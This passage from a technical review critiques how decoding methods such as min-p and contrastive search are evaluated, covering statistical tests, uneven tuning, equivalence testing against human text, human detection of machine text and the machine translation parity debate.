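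Testing whether min-p is "consistently" better requires a different test, because the claim is that min-p is better in every comparison. The null hypothesis of an intersection-union test is that min-p is not better in at least one of the 12 comparisons. Researchers can reject it only if all 12 tests are significant, so the p-value is the largest of the 12, which is 0.378. This test needs no Bonferroni correction, since adding comparisons makes it harder to pass. Even if min-p were better in every comparison and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, 12 independent tests would all be significant only 7% of the time.

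So the study can't support the claim that min-p is consistently better, but it does contain some evidence for min-p. All 12 differences are in its favour, and five of them are significant, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The tests share raters and stories, though, so they are less informative than 12 independent ones. The Bonferroni correction shows which individual comparisons are convincing, not whether min-p did better overall. A single test on each rater's average across the high-diversity conditions would have addressed that. Schaeffer and colleagues go too far when they conclude that min-p doesn't improve quality or diversity, since a non-significant result is not evidence that the methods are equal. They add that new evidence could change their conclusions.

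At temperature 1, though, there is almost no evidence that min-p is better than plain sampling. The raters' comments also give little support for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that participants frequently described min-p's stories as more coherent and creative, but Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the comments by preferred method and found that more raters had chosen plain sampling than min-p.

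Every rater read the same three stories for each method and condition, so even with a correction for multiple tests, the t-tests wouldn't account for the chance that another run would have produced better or worse stories.

### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study that used more common settings, 0.1 and 0.05 for min-p and 0.9 and 0.95 for nucleus sampling. They gave raters one complete story per condition instead of three short samples. They also changed the instructions to ask raters to read closely and penalize incoherence, because the first group had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a clearly incoherent passage. The averages are consistent with a panel of 30 raters. Each cell below gives quality, then diversity.

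| Temperature and cut-off | Plain | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tighter | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 |
| 1, looser | 7.20 / 6.50 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2, tighter | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 |
| 2, looser | 1.30 / 1.33 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3, tighter | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 |
| 3, looser | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

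Nguyen and colleagues emphasize the high-temperature rows, where the other methods collapse and min-p doesn't. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's scores are lower there than at other settings, so someone who wants good stories has no reason to use those temperatures. Min-p clearly tolerates high temperatures better, which is useful to someone who can't tune the temperature or has to set it high. But at their best settings the three methods scored 7.57, 7.43 and 7.37 for quality, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. Those scores differ by less than two measurements of the same method do. Plain sampling has no cut-off, so its two rows at temperature 1 use the same method, and they differ by 0.23.

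Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published data give min-p a diversity score of 5.80, not 7.80, at temperature 2 with the looser cut-off. If 7.80 were right, it would be the highest diversity score in the study, and some writers might accept a quality score of 6.03 in return. With 5.80, that setting is worse on both quality and diversity than min-p at temperature 1. The diversity scores are hard to interpret in any case, because a rater who reads one story per condition can't judge how much a method's stories differ from each other.

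The studies also used different software. In the first, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the program applied the temperature after the cut-off, so a high temperature could only even out the probabilities of the tokens that survived. In the second, it applied the temperature first, so a high temperature could lift unlikely tokens over the cut-off. That would explain why nucleus sampling collapsed only in the second study. It doesn't explain the drop in scores for plain sampling, where the order makes no difference. The broken passage that scored 7 or 8 came from plain sampling at temperature 3, and the second panel gave that setting 1.00. Stricter instructions may account for part of this drop. The first study's "plain" sampling may also have had a default cut-off that nobody noticed, but that is a guess.

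Nguyen and colleagues also added the missing scores to the table. They withdrew their statement that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the number came from a keyword search with many false matches, and instead listed major projects that include it as an option. The reviewers had praised the original number, although popularity is weak evidence of better text. Nguyen and colleagues kept the phrase "clear preference" in the abstract. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, reports that conferences have rejected the re-analysis several times, and that reviewers at one of them sent it for an ethics review because of its accusatory framing.

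### More settings, more chances to win

The re-analysis began with a Stanford PhD student's failed attempt to improve on min-p. Schaeffer (2025) says in the blog version of *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that the student tried for three months and came to feel that selective reporting could make any method look like the winner.

The min-p paper's test with a judge model shows how this can happen. For each setting, GPT-4 Turbo compared about 700 responses to creative writing prompts with responses from plain sampling at temperature 1. OpenChat 3.5, a small chat model, wrote the responses. The main table gave min-p a win rate of 52.01% and nucleus sampling 50.07%, both at temperature 1. Nucleus sampling would have come out ahead if the table had instead reported min-p with a fraction of 0.1 (50.14%) and nucleus sampling with p = 0.98 (50.43%). Each rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points,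 so neither order is evidence that one method is better.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p was tried with more than twice as many settings as nucleus sampling in this test and more than ten times as many as plain sampling. Trying more settings can raise a method's best score either by finding a better setting or by giving random error more chances to produce a high score. If every setting of two methods is equally good and the errors are independent, a method that gets ten tries has a 10 in 11 chance of beating one that gets a single try. With the margin of error above, its best score will be about 2.9 points higher on average.

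Repeating the winning setting is a simple way to check for this. Min-p's best win rate, 56.54%, came at temperature 1.5 with a fraction of 0.1. The full results that Nguyen and colleagues later published include a second run of that setting with a different random seed, which had a win rate of 52.86%. The margin of error is 3.7 points, so the second run alone wouldn't show that min-p beat plain sampling.

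Schaeffer and colleagues also compared methods on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, trying the same number of settings for each method. They ran nine models, each before and after instruction training, at 31 temperatures, with six cut-offs for every method that has one. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each method, kept the best score, and averaged it over 150 repeats. In 15 of the 18 cases the method made little difference, and in the other three nucleus sampling did better. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts. With a different format the results were almost the same, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 chat models.

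This is good evidence against the claim that min-p improves maths scores, but weaker evidence about stories. A maths problem has one right answer, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where every method mostly picks the most likely token. So the best scores would be close even if the methods produced very different fiction.

### Why a shared opponent doesn't settle it

In the GPT-4 Turbo test, min-p and nucleus sampling never met. Each played against plain sampling, and readers had to compare the two win rates. That can give the wrong answer even with a perfectly consistent judge. In this invented example, a judge ranks responses from method A, method B and plain sampling on every prompt:

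| Share of prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | B | A | Plain |
| 48% | Plain | B | A |
| 4% | A | Plain | B |

Comparing two decoding methods through a third can be misleading. For example, method A could beat plain sampling on 52% of prompts and method B on only 48%, even though B beats A on 96%. Judge models can add to the problem because they sometimes rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Comparing A with B directly takes no more judgements than comparing each with a third method.

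Nguyen and colleagues later ran a direct comparison in which GPT-4o scored pairs of stories, presented in random order, on five criteria. At temperature 1, min-p had a higher average than nucleus sampling in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is some of the better evidence for min-p at an ordinary temperature, but it is limited because the test used only three story prompts and two small models, and the averages are consistent with nine stories per setting.

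### Rankings change with the metric, the model and the task

In *Decoding Decoded*, whether contrastive search beats nucleus sampling depends on the settings compared. Garces Arias and colleagues combined diversity, coherence and MAUVE into one score out of 100. Contrastive search scored 74 at its best setting, while nucleus sampling scored 63 at p = 0.6 and 85 at p = 0.95.

The best method also depends on the metric. Beam search had the highest coherence score, plain sampling at temperature 1 had the highest MAUVE score, and an adaptive version of contrastive search had the highest diversity and combined scores. The adaptive method's scores can't be compared fairly with the others, because the researchers ran it on only one model and averaged the other methods' scores over seven. Its combined score was only 0.4 points higher than nucleus sampling's. The researchers also found that the best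 settings varied across models and tasks, so even a fair average might not identify the best choice for a particular model or task.

Changing the task can affect how decoding methods behave as well as how they rank. Wiher and colleagues found that the tradeoff between quality and variety depends heavily on the task, and that beam search's well-known length bias also varies. They also noted that researchers often test a decoding method on a single task.

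### Does the choice still matter for chat models?

The choice of decoding method now seems to matter much less for quality at ordinary temperatures than it did for GPT-2. In the GPT-4 Turbo test, Nguyen and colleagues tried 11 settings of plain, nucleus and min-p sampling besides the baseline, at temperatures of 0.8 and 1. Each won between 47.8% and 52.0% of its comparisons with the baseline, so none was clearly better or worse. Greedy search, which made GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly, won 46.6%.

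Extreme settings can still ruin a chat model's output. At temperature 1.5, nucleus sampling with p between 0.9 and 0.98 won at most about 2% of comparisons, on a smaller set of 97 responses. Llama 3.1 70B also did much worse on maths problems at a high temperature. At temperature 0.7, it solved between 92.4% and 93.5% of them with plain sampling, nucleus sampling or min-p. At temperature 3, it solved 0.08% with either plain or nucleus sampling and 61% with min-p at a fraction of 0.2, still well below the results at temperature 0.7.

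Chat models tend to give similar answers to the same question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p would make the answers more varied. With min-p, 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8, according to Schaeffer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the solution has to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other decoding methods.

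The objection is reasonable, but other evidence suggests that decoding alone won't be enough. Min-p only removes tokens, so at a given temperature it leaves the model fewer options than plain sampling does. It can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable. In the test that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, a higher temperature more than doubled the models' coverage of human answers but closed less than half of the gap between the models and a second group of people.

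### Checking a new claim

New decoding methods keep appearing, often with min-p as the one to beat. These checks catch most of the problems above:

- Look for plain sampling and a well-tuned nucleus sampling among the rivals. *Top-H Decoding* reports an improvement over min-p of "up to 25.63%" on creative writing. A win over min-p means less if min-p itself has no clear lead over simpler methods, and "up to" gives only the largest gap.
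- Count the settings each method got, including temperatures. According to Schaeffer, the main results for p-less sampling, an ICLR oral in 2026, compare it with rivals at single default settings. When its inventors tried more settings on maths problems with a Llama 2 model, nucleus sampling scored 0.264 and p-less 0.267.
- Check what "no settings to tune" means. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, describe their method that way and report that it beats nucleus, top-k and min-p sampling. It adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The strength of this adjustment comes from held-out text or from a larger model's output on the same task. A fair test would let the rivals tune on the same material.
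- See whether temperature differs along with the method. In the human evaluation of p-less sampling, raters compared it at temperature 2 with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so the result mixes two changes.
- Find the absolute scores where the new method wins. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) describes top-k, nucleus and even min-p sampling as extremely sensitive to temperature. A method that fixes this is useful, but it may not write better than the others do at a temperature that suits them.
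- Match the statistics to the wording. "Better on average" needs one test chosen in advance, and "better in every setting" needs every comparison to succeed. Either way, the result should give an interval for the difference between the two methods.
- Count the prompts and separate texts as well as the raters, and see whether the winning setting wins again with a new random seed.
- Prefer results for the model and the kind of writing you intend to use. If the texts and individual scores are public, recalculate at least one number from the main table.

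## Did machine text match human text in 12 of 16 languages?

Most papers on decoding methods claim only to beat other methods, but Su and Collier also compared contrastive search with human writing. They concluded that it "performs comparably with human-level performances" in 12 of 16 languages. Two weeks later, Hugging Face wrote in *Generating Human-level Text with Contrastive Search in Transformers* (2022) that the method could write human-level text "across 16 languages", without mentioning the four exceptions.

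### Why 16 languages?

The study began with how models represent tokens, because contrastive search penalizes a candidate token if its representation resembles that of an earlier token. If a model gives nearly all tokens similar representations, every candidate gets about the same penalty, and the method becomes greedy search. The smallest English GPT-2 has this problem. When Su and colleagues used contrastive search with it, raters gave the text 2.29 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.32 for nucleus sampling. Extra training that pushed the representations apart solved the problem, but this is expensive for large models.

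Su and Collier measured the isotropy of 38 models in 16 languages. Isotropy is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two tokens in the same text. The small and medium English GPT-2 models scored 0.10 and 0.25, and all the others scored above 0.5. This suggested that contrastive search would work on nearly any model without modification, which the human evaluation tested.

### The set-up

The prefixes were the first 16 tokens of Wikipedia texts, and the models continued them for up to 64 tokens, which in English is two or three sentences. Each language had its own GPT-2-type model, tiny by current standards. Eleven of these had 117 million parameters, the German and Dutch models had 345 million, the English and Russian models had 774 million, and the Korean model had more than a billion.

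Raters compared contrastive search with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, and separately with the human text. For each pair, they considered coherence, fluency and informativeness, and either chose the better text overall or called the pair neutral.

Su and Collier write that they followed the protocol from their English test on web documents, which had 200 prefixes and five raters, but they don't give the number of prefixes or raters for each language. They also don't report inter-rater agreement or explain how they cut the human texts to length. The front page of their code repository includes the result for 12 of 16 languages but has no mention of any release of the raters' individual verdicts.

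The tuning was slightly uneven. Contrastive search used α = 0.6 in every language and a k between 3 and 5 depending on the language, while nucleus sampling used the same p in every language. The researchers list the contrastive search settings in an appendix but don't explain there how they chose k. Varying k could have given contrastive search an advantage over nucleus sampling, but k varied so little that the advantage was probably small.

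### The results

Each cell gives the percentages of verdicts for contrastive search, for neither, and for the opponent. The languages are ordered from contrastive search's largest lead over human text to its largest deficit.

| Language | k | Contrastive / tie / nucleus | Contrastive / tie / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4 | 85.6 / 10.2 / 4.2 | 33.2 / 40.0 / 26.8 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 75.8 / 13.1 / 11.1 | 30.2 / 43.9 / 25.9 |
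| Korean | 3 | 69.2 / 12.3 / 18.5 | 29.8 / 44.6 / 25.6 |
| German | 4 | 76.8 / 13.3 / 9.9 | 30.2 / 43.0 / 26.3 |
| Chinese | 3 | 92.7 / 4.9 / 2.4 | 30.4 / 41.8 / 27.8 |
| Arabic | 3 | 84.1 / 2.0 / 13.9 | 24.6 / 52.6 / 22.8 |
| French | 3 | 86.3 / 2.7 / 11.0 | 22.8 / 53.1 / 24.1 |
| English | 4 | 72.3 / 15.6 / 12.1 | 23.3 / 51.9 / 24.8 |
| Bengali | 3 | 73.7 / 8.1 / 18.2 | 24.8 / 48.6 / 26.6 |
| Italian | 3 | 69.7 / 11.9 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 50.2 / 26.1 |
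| Spanish | 3 | 71.2 / 20.0 / 8.8 | 16.3 / 63.9 / 19.8 |
| Japanese | 5 | 62.1 / 18.0 / 19.9 | 30.3 / 33.1 / 36.6 |
| Thai | 3 | 68.1 / 4.3 / 27.6 | 18.9 / 49.4 / 31.7 |
| Hindi | 3 | 47.9 / 20.8 / 31.3 | 20.4 / 43.5 / 36.1 |
| Russian | 4 | 48.2 / 21.3 / 30.5 | 18.9 / 41.3 / 39.8 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 65.4 / 6.0 / 28.6 | 16.9 / 44.3 / 38.8 |

Contrastive search beat nucleus sampling in every language. Even in Hindi, where its lead was smallest, 200 independent verdicts would give p = 0.01.

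Human text won clearly in Thai, Hindi, Russian and Indonesian. In the other 12 languages, machine text had a small lead in six and human text in six. Model size doesn't explain this, since the Russian model was one of the largest and the Portuguese model one of the smallest. But the four languages where human text won clearly are also the four where nucleus sampling got the most votes. Contrastive search did relatively badly in those languages against both human text and nucleus sampling, so the raters were probably reacting to weaker text.

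In the English test on web documents, contrastive search beat locally typical sampling by 71.2% to 13.5%, top-k sampling by 68.7% to 16.6% and nucleus sampling by 64.2% to 20.3%. Against human text, it won 19.9% of verdicts, lost 22.2% and tied 57.9%, a result Su and Collier also call comparable.

### What "comparable" means here

Su and Collier call two sources comparable when a sign test gives a p-value above 0.4. A p-value that high means the observed split is unsurprising if the texts are equally good, but it may be just as unsurprising if they aren't.

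Suppose 200 independent verdicts on English text include 104 ties, about the share in the table. The other 96 verdicts give p above 0.4 for any split from 48–48 to 52–44. If readers really prefer human text in 55% of untied verdicts, researchers still have a 45% chance of calling the texts comparable. With five times as many verdicts, the chance drops to about 10%. Under this rule, researchers who collect less data are therefore more likely to mistake a real difference for no difference.

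The rule also rejects some texts that really are equal. When there is no real preference, p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40% fall below 0.4. If machine and human text were exactly equal in all 12 languages, we would expect about seven to pass, and all 12 would pass less than 1% of the time. Yet no language in Su and Collier's table has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.4.

### Recalculating the p-values

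A sign test can check the labels, but it needs the number of independent verdicts as well as the printed percentages. If each of 200 prefixes had five raters, each comparison had 1,000 verdicts, but these would count as only 200 independent ones if the five raters always agreed.

The percentages themselves fit 1,000 verdicts. They can't be counts out of 200, because 71.2% of 200 is 142.4. Counts out of 1,000 would give exact tenths of a percent, and in 35 of the 36 comparisons the three shares do add up to exactly 100.0. (The German comparison with human text adds up to 99.5, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

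| Language | Machine's lead, in points | p with 200 independent verdicts | p with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +6.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Portuguese | +4.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Korean | +4.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| German | +3.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | +2.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Arabic | +1.8 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| French | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| English | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Bengali | −1.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Italian | −2.4 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
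| Spanish | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Japanese | −6.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

With 200 independent verdicts, all of the 12 languages except Japanese and Dutch would meet Su and Collier's rule. With 1,000, only Arabic, French, English and Bengali would meet it. Human text would be significantly better in Japanese, and machine text would be significantly better in Dutch. The result on English web documents would also fail the rule, with p = 0.28.

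The number of independent verdicts could be even lower than 200, because each rater's taste affects many verdicts. But Dutch has p above 0.4 only with fewer than about 134 independent verdicts, and Thai, which Su and Collier label a significant win for human text, needs at least that many to be significant. Both labels can be right only if the number differed between languages, or if Su and Collier tested something other than the printed percentages, such as one combined result per prefix.

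Su and Collier don't name their unit of analysis, so it is unclear which of these applies. "12 of 16" is a count of labels, and depending on the unit, it could have been ten or four. The percentages are therefore more useful than the labels.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the two texts differ by at least some margin, and the data have to show that they don't. The steps are:

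1. Before collecting data, choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter to readers.
2. Calculate the machine's lead, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses, with ties included in the total.
3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the lead.
4. Call the texts equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin on both sides.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large human lead and one against a large machine lead. The interval is wider when there are fewer verdicts, so it is harder for a small study to pass.

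In the 16-language test, contrastive search won 23.3% of the English verdicts and lost 24.8%, a lead of −1.5 points. For n independent verdicts, with w the share of wins and l the share of losses, the standard error is

√((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

With n = 200, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the 90% interval is −1.5 ± 1.645 × 4.9. The table also gives the interval for 1,000 verdicts and for 455, the effective sample size of 1,000 verdicts if verdicts on the same prefix have a correlation of 0.3.

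| Independent verdicts | 90% interval for the machine's lead | Inside ±10 points? | Inside ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −9.6 to 6.6 | yes | no |
| 455 | −6.8 to 3.8 | yes | no |
| 1,000 | −5.1 to 2.1 | yes | no |

So whether English passes depends on the margin. Ten points is generous. It would allow human text to win 29% of verdicts and lose 19%, which is three out of every five untied verdicts. It is also not far below the 12.8-point lead in Thai that Su and Collier count as a clear human win. With a margin of five points, French alone would pass, and only if all 1,000 verdicts were independent. (These margins are illustrations. A real test would need one chosen in advance.)

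If the texts were truly equal and raters called as many ties as they did in English, a study would need about 1,650 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. With five raters per prefix and a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, that means about 720 prefixes.

Researchers who only want to show that machine text is no worse than human text can use a non-inferiority test, which checks one end of the interval. For Dutch, 200 independent verdicts give an interval from −2.6 to 15.4. Dutch fails the equivalence test with either margin because machine text may be much better, but it passes a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin because the lower end is above −5. German, Korean and Portuguese also pass, by less than a point.

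### Equal texts or an insensitive test?

Even passing an equivalence test would not settle whether machine text matched human text. Raters called a tie in 33% to 64% of the comparisons with human text, and every tie pulls the lead towards zero. If raters skim the texts and press "neutral" whenever nothing looks wrong, almost any two readable texts will pass as equivalent.

How often raters report a tie depends heavily on what they are judging. In *GUARD* (2025), which compares a new decoding method with an adaptive version of contrastive search, raters found the two methods similar in fluency in 67% of cases but in coherence in only 32%. Su and Collier's raters combined three criteria into one verdict, so a tie could mean that the texts were equal on all three, or that one was more fluent and the other more informative.

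Short texts probably produce more ties because they leave less room for mistakes. Su and Collier print a much longer continuation of the story about English-speaking unicorns, which GPT-2 Large wrote with contrastive search, and praise its coherent semantics and structure. More than 200 words in, the herd includes a male and two females, but the text then describes three females: the male's mother and "the other two", who "were her daughters". A rater who read only the first 64 tokens would miss this mistake.

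The comparisons with nucleus sampling give some evidence that the raters were paying attention. In French, raters called a tie in 2.7% of the comparisons with nucleus sampling and 53.1% of the comparisons with human text. Raters who pressed "neutral" out of boredom would have done so in both. But a model with 117 million parameters can make glaring mistakes when sampling at p = 0.95, so the low tie rate shows only that raters noticed large differences.

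Another result from the same paper makes the ties harder to interpret. Su and Collier had raters compare text from two GPT-2 Large models that were identical except that one had extra training for contrastive search. Raters called 44.9% of those pairs ties, compared with 57.9% for machine and human text on web documents. The two tests used different texts and lengths, but two nearly identical models should tie more often than a machine and a person.

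Control texts can show what a tie means. Researchers mix in some pairs for which they already know the right answer, without telling the raters:

- For a known-bad control, they take a human continuation and damage it, for instance by adding a contradiction or swapping in a sentence from another article. Raters then compare it with the original.
- For a known-good control, they pair the human continuation with another of similar quality, such as one by a second writer or a careful paraphrase. The wins should split about evenly, and the number of ties shows how often raters call a tie when the texts really are equally good.

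These invented numbers show how the results might look. Each cell gives wins for the first text, ties, and wins for the second.

| Pair | Sensitive test | Insensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text, human text | 23 / 52 / 25 | 23 / 52 / 25 |
| Second human text, human text | 24 / 52 / 24 | 24 / 52 / 24 |
| Human text with a contradiction, human text | 10 / 30 / 60 | 23 / 50 / 27 |

The first two rows are the same in both cases, so a study that included only those pairs couldn't distinguish the two cases. In the insensitive test, raters hardly notice the contradiction, so their failure to prefer human text to machine text means little. Liu and colleagues applied the same logic to automatic metrics when they compared damaged passages with harmless paraphrases.

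Controls with different amounts of damage would also help researchers choose a margin. If human text beats a version with one factual contradiction by 20 points, a margin of 10 would mean tolerating about half the effect of a contradiction, which is easier to judge than a number of points alone.

Su and Collier report no controls of this kind. They could easily have added a direct comparison between nucleus sampling and human text. In French, raters preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling by 86.3% to 11.0%. If human text is as good as contrastive search, raters should prefer it to nucleus sampling by a similar margin.

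### What the verdicts support

The best-supported finding is that raters preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 for short Wikipedia continuations by GPT-2-type models. They did so in all 16 languages, usually by a wide margin. A lower p might have narrowed the gap, since small models are especially likely to produce nonsense when they can sample unlikely tokens.

The comparison with human text supports a weaker claim than "human-level". Even if only 200 verdicts per language were independent, a human lead of more than about 11 points is unlikely in 11 of the 12 languages, as is a lead of more than about 16 points in Japanese. This is impressive for models this small, but it applies only to two or three sentences in an encyclopedia style, and such texts may be hard to tell apart whoever wrote them. The raters also judged whether a text was coherent, fluent and interesting,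 not whether it was true.

### Other ratings against human text

When raters scored longer texts on separate criteria, human writing did better. In the paper that introduced contrastive search, Su and colleagues had five raters score 128-token continuations of Wikipedia articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The machine continuations came from GPT-2 Large with the extra training.

| Criterion | Contrastive search | Human text | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
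|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.33 | 3.70 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 3.66 | 3.71 | 0.64 |
| Informativeness | 3.98 | 4.21 | 0.70 |

Su and colleagues applied the same rule, p above 0.4, and called only fluency comparable. A single overall judgment could have hidden the gap in coherence. They also tested conversational replies. In English, human replies scored higher on all three criteria. In Chinese, contrastive search scored higher than human replies on fluency (3.96 to 3.76) and came within 0.1 points of them on the other two criteria.

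A later English comparison by Garces Arias and colleagues was less favourable to contrastive search. In their LMU ratings of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 2.30 out of 5, against 3.26 for human text. They used k = 10 and α = 0.6, which allowed more candidates than Su and Collier did.

A decoding method's settings can make a big difference to its score. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias and colleagues had five native English speakers rank texts from many settings. With Mistral 7B on Wikipedia text, contrastive search tied for the highest score, 97.5, at k = 5 and α = 0.6, and got the lowest, 2.5, at k = 50 and α = 1.

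But k = 10 isn't always a bad choice, since with α = 0.6 it got the highest score for Mistral's news texts, also 97.5. That may have been luck, because the raters saw only one prompt from each collection, or contrastive search may suit Mistral better than Qwen.

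## Can readers tell machine text from human text, and which do they prefer?

Su and Collier asked raters which text was better, while other researchers ask which text a person wrote. A text that passes as human isn't necessarily a good one. The result also depends heavily on who the raters are and how the texts are shown to them.

### Untrained raters and GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 Mechanical Turk workers judged English stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words and labelled each definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. About half the passages were by people, and the rest came from either GPT-2 XL or GPT-3, a 2020 model. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

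The workers underestimated what the model could do. They labelled 64% of GPT-3's stories as human, compared with about 60% of human-written stories. Many based their answers on spelling, grammar or style, which are poor clues because GPT-3 writes fluently. They also disagreed about whether formal language or a spelling mistake was a sign of a person or a machine. Agreement between workers was close to zero, yet they chose "definitely" for about half of their answers.

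Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of workers one of three kinds of brief training before they judged GPT-3's texts. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice passages with explained answers, and 53% after three practice pairs of human and machine text. Only the practice passages made a significant difference to accuracy. They also raised the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%, so this training changed what workers paid attention to more than how often they were right.

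Regular use of language models seems to help more. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests. In one, which used answers from GPT-3.5 (Guo and colleagues, 2023), frequent users of language models were right more than 90% of the time, while people who rarely or never used them were right 48% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. In another (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people who often used ChatGPT for writing were almost always right, even when the machine text had been paraphrased.

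### The dispute over translation

Researchers in machine translation had a similar argument about raters. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professionals. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese. The system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a significant difference, but as with the 12 languages, that isn't evidence of equivalence.

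Part of the problem was the test material. About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences had been translated from English, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and so easier for a machine to translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, reanalysed the same crowd workers' scores for only the sentences originally written in Chinese. For those sentences, the human translation was significantly better, so the parity result did not hold.

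Machine translations also did better when raters saw only one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations, either as single sentences or as whole news articles. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese original, and others judged fluency from the English alone.

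| Criterion and unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Translators who judged whole articles significantly preferred the human translations for accuracy (p = 0.03), but the test treats all verdicts as independent, although more than one translator judged each article. Their preference for the human translations was much clearer for fluency.

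Translation experience matters too. Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three language researchers without translation qualifications to rank the translations. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations, and agreed with each other more (kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers). With only five raters, this is weak evidence about professionals in general.

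Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked every error in translations from ten sources, some human and some machine. Major errors usually added five penalty points and minor ones usually added one. Crowd workers had earlier ranked one of the two human Chinese-to-English translations last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. It averaged 3.62 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation.

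Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals score each segment from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and this group still ranked both human translations above all the machine translations. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked a machine translation first and the human translation from the earlier evaluation seventh, so error marking doesn't explain the difference between professionals and crowd workers.

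Whether a system appears to match human translation can depend as much on which human translation it is compared with as on who the raters are. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation of the Chinese articles, which an editor revised heavily for fluency. Translators judging whole articles found the first translation more accurate than the second by 64% to 27%, a wider margin than the first had over the machine. The second translation's lead over the machine, 50% to 41%, wasn't significant. In Microsoft's original test, the official human reference had scored only 62.1, nearly seven points below the system.

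Professional translation isn't always clearly better, either. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) tested machine translation systems built for particular subject areas. Human and machine translations had similar numbers of segments with wrong terminology, omissions or typographical problems. The systems in this dispute also date from 2017 to 2020, and *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human references are no longer the best translations.

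### Expert readers in nine languages

Wang and colleagues tested how well people can identify machine text under favourable conditions. They recruited 19 native speakers, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, all with experience with language models. The machine texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from about the same time, including some built for a particular language. In most tests, raters saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the human one. Some raters saw labelled examples first.

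| Language | Texts | Raters per test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Tweets in four dialects, one at a time | 1 | 50.1% |
| Arabic | Article summaries | 1 | 82.0% |
| Arabic | News, two collections | 1 | 92.7% and 100% |
| Chinese | Answers on the question site Zhihu | 1 to 5 | 98.0% to 100% |
| Chinese | School essays | 1 to 3 | 97.0% to 98.0% |
| Chinese | Government reports, one human text among three | 1 | 97.2% |
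| English | Summaries of peer reviews | 1 | 99.8% |
| Hindi | News | 1 | 85.2% |
| Italian | News, three models | 1 | 88.0% to 100% |
| Japanese | News | 2 | 86.4% |
| Kazakh | Wikipedia | 2 | 79.7% |
| Russian | News | 1 | 100% |
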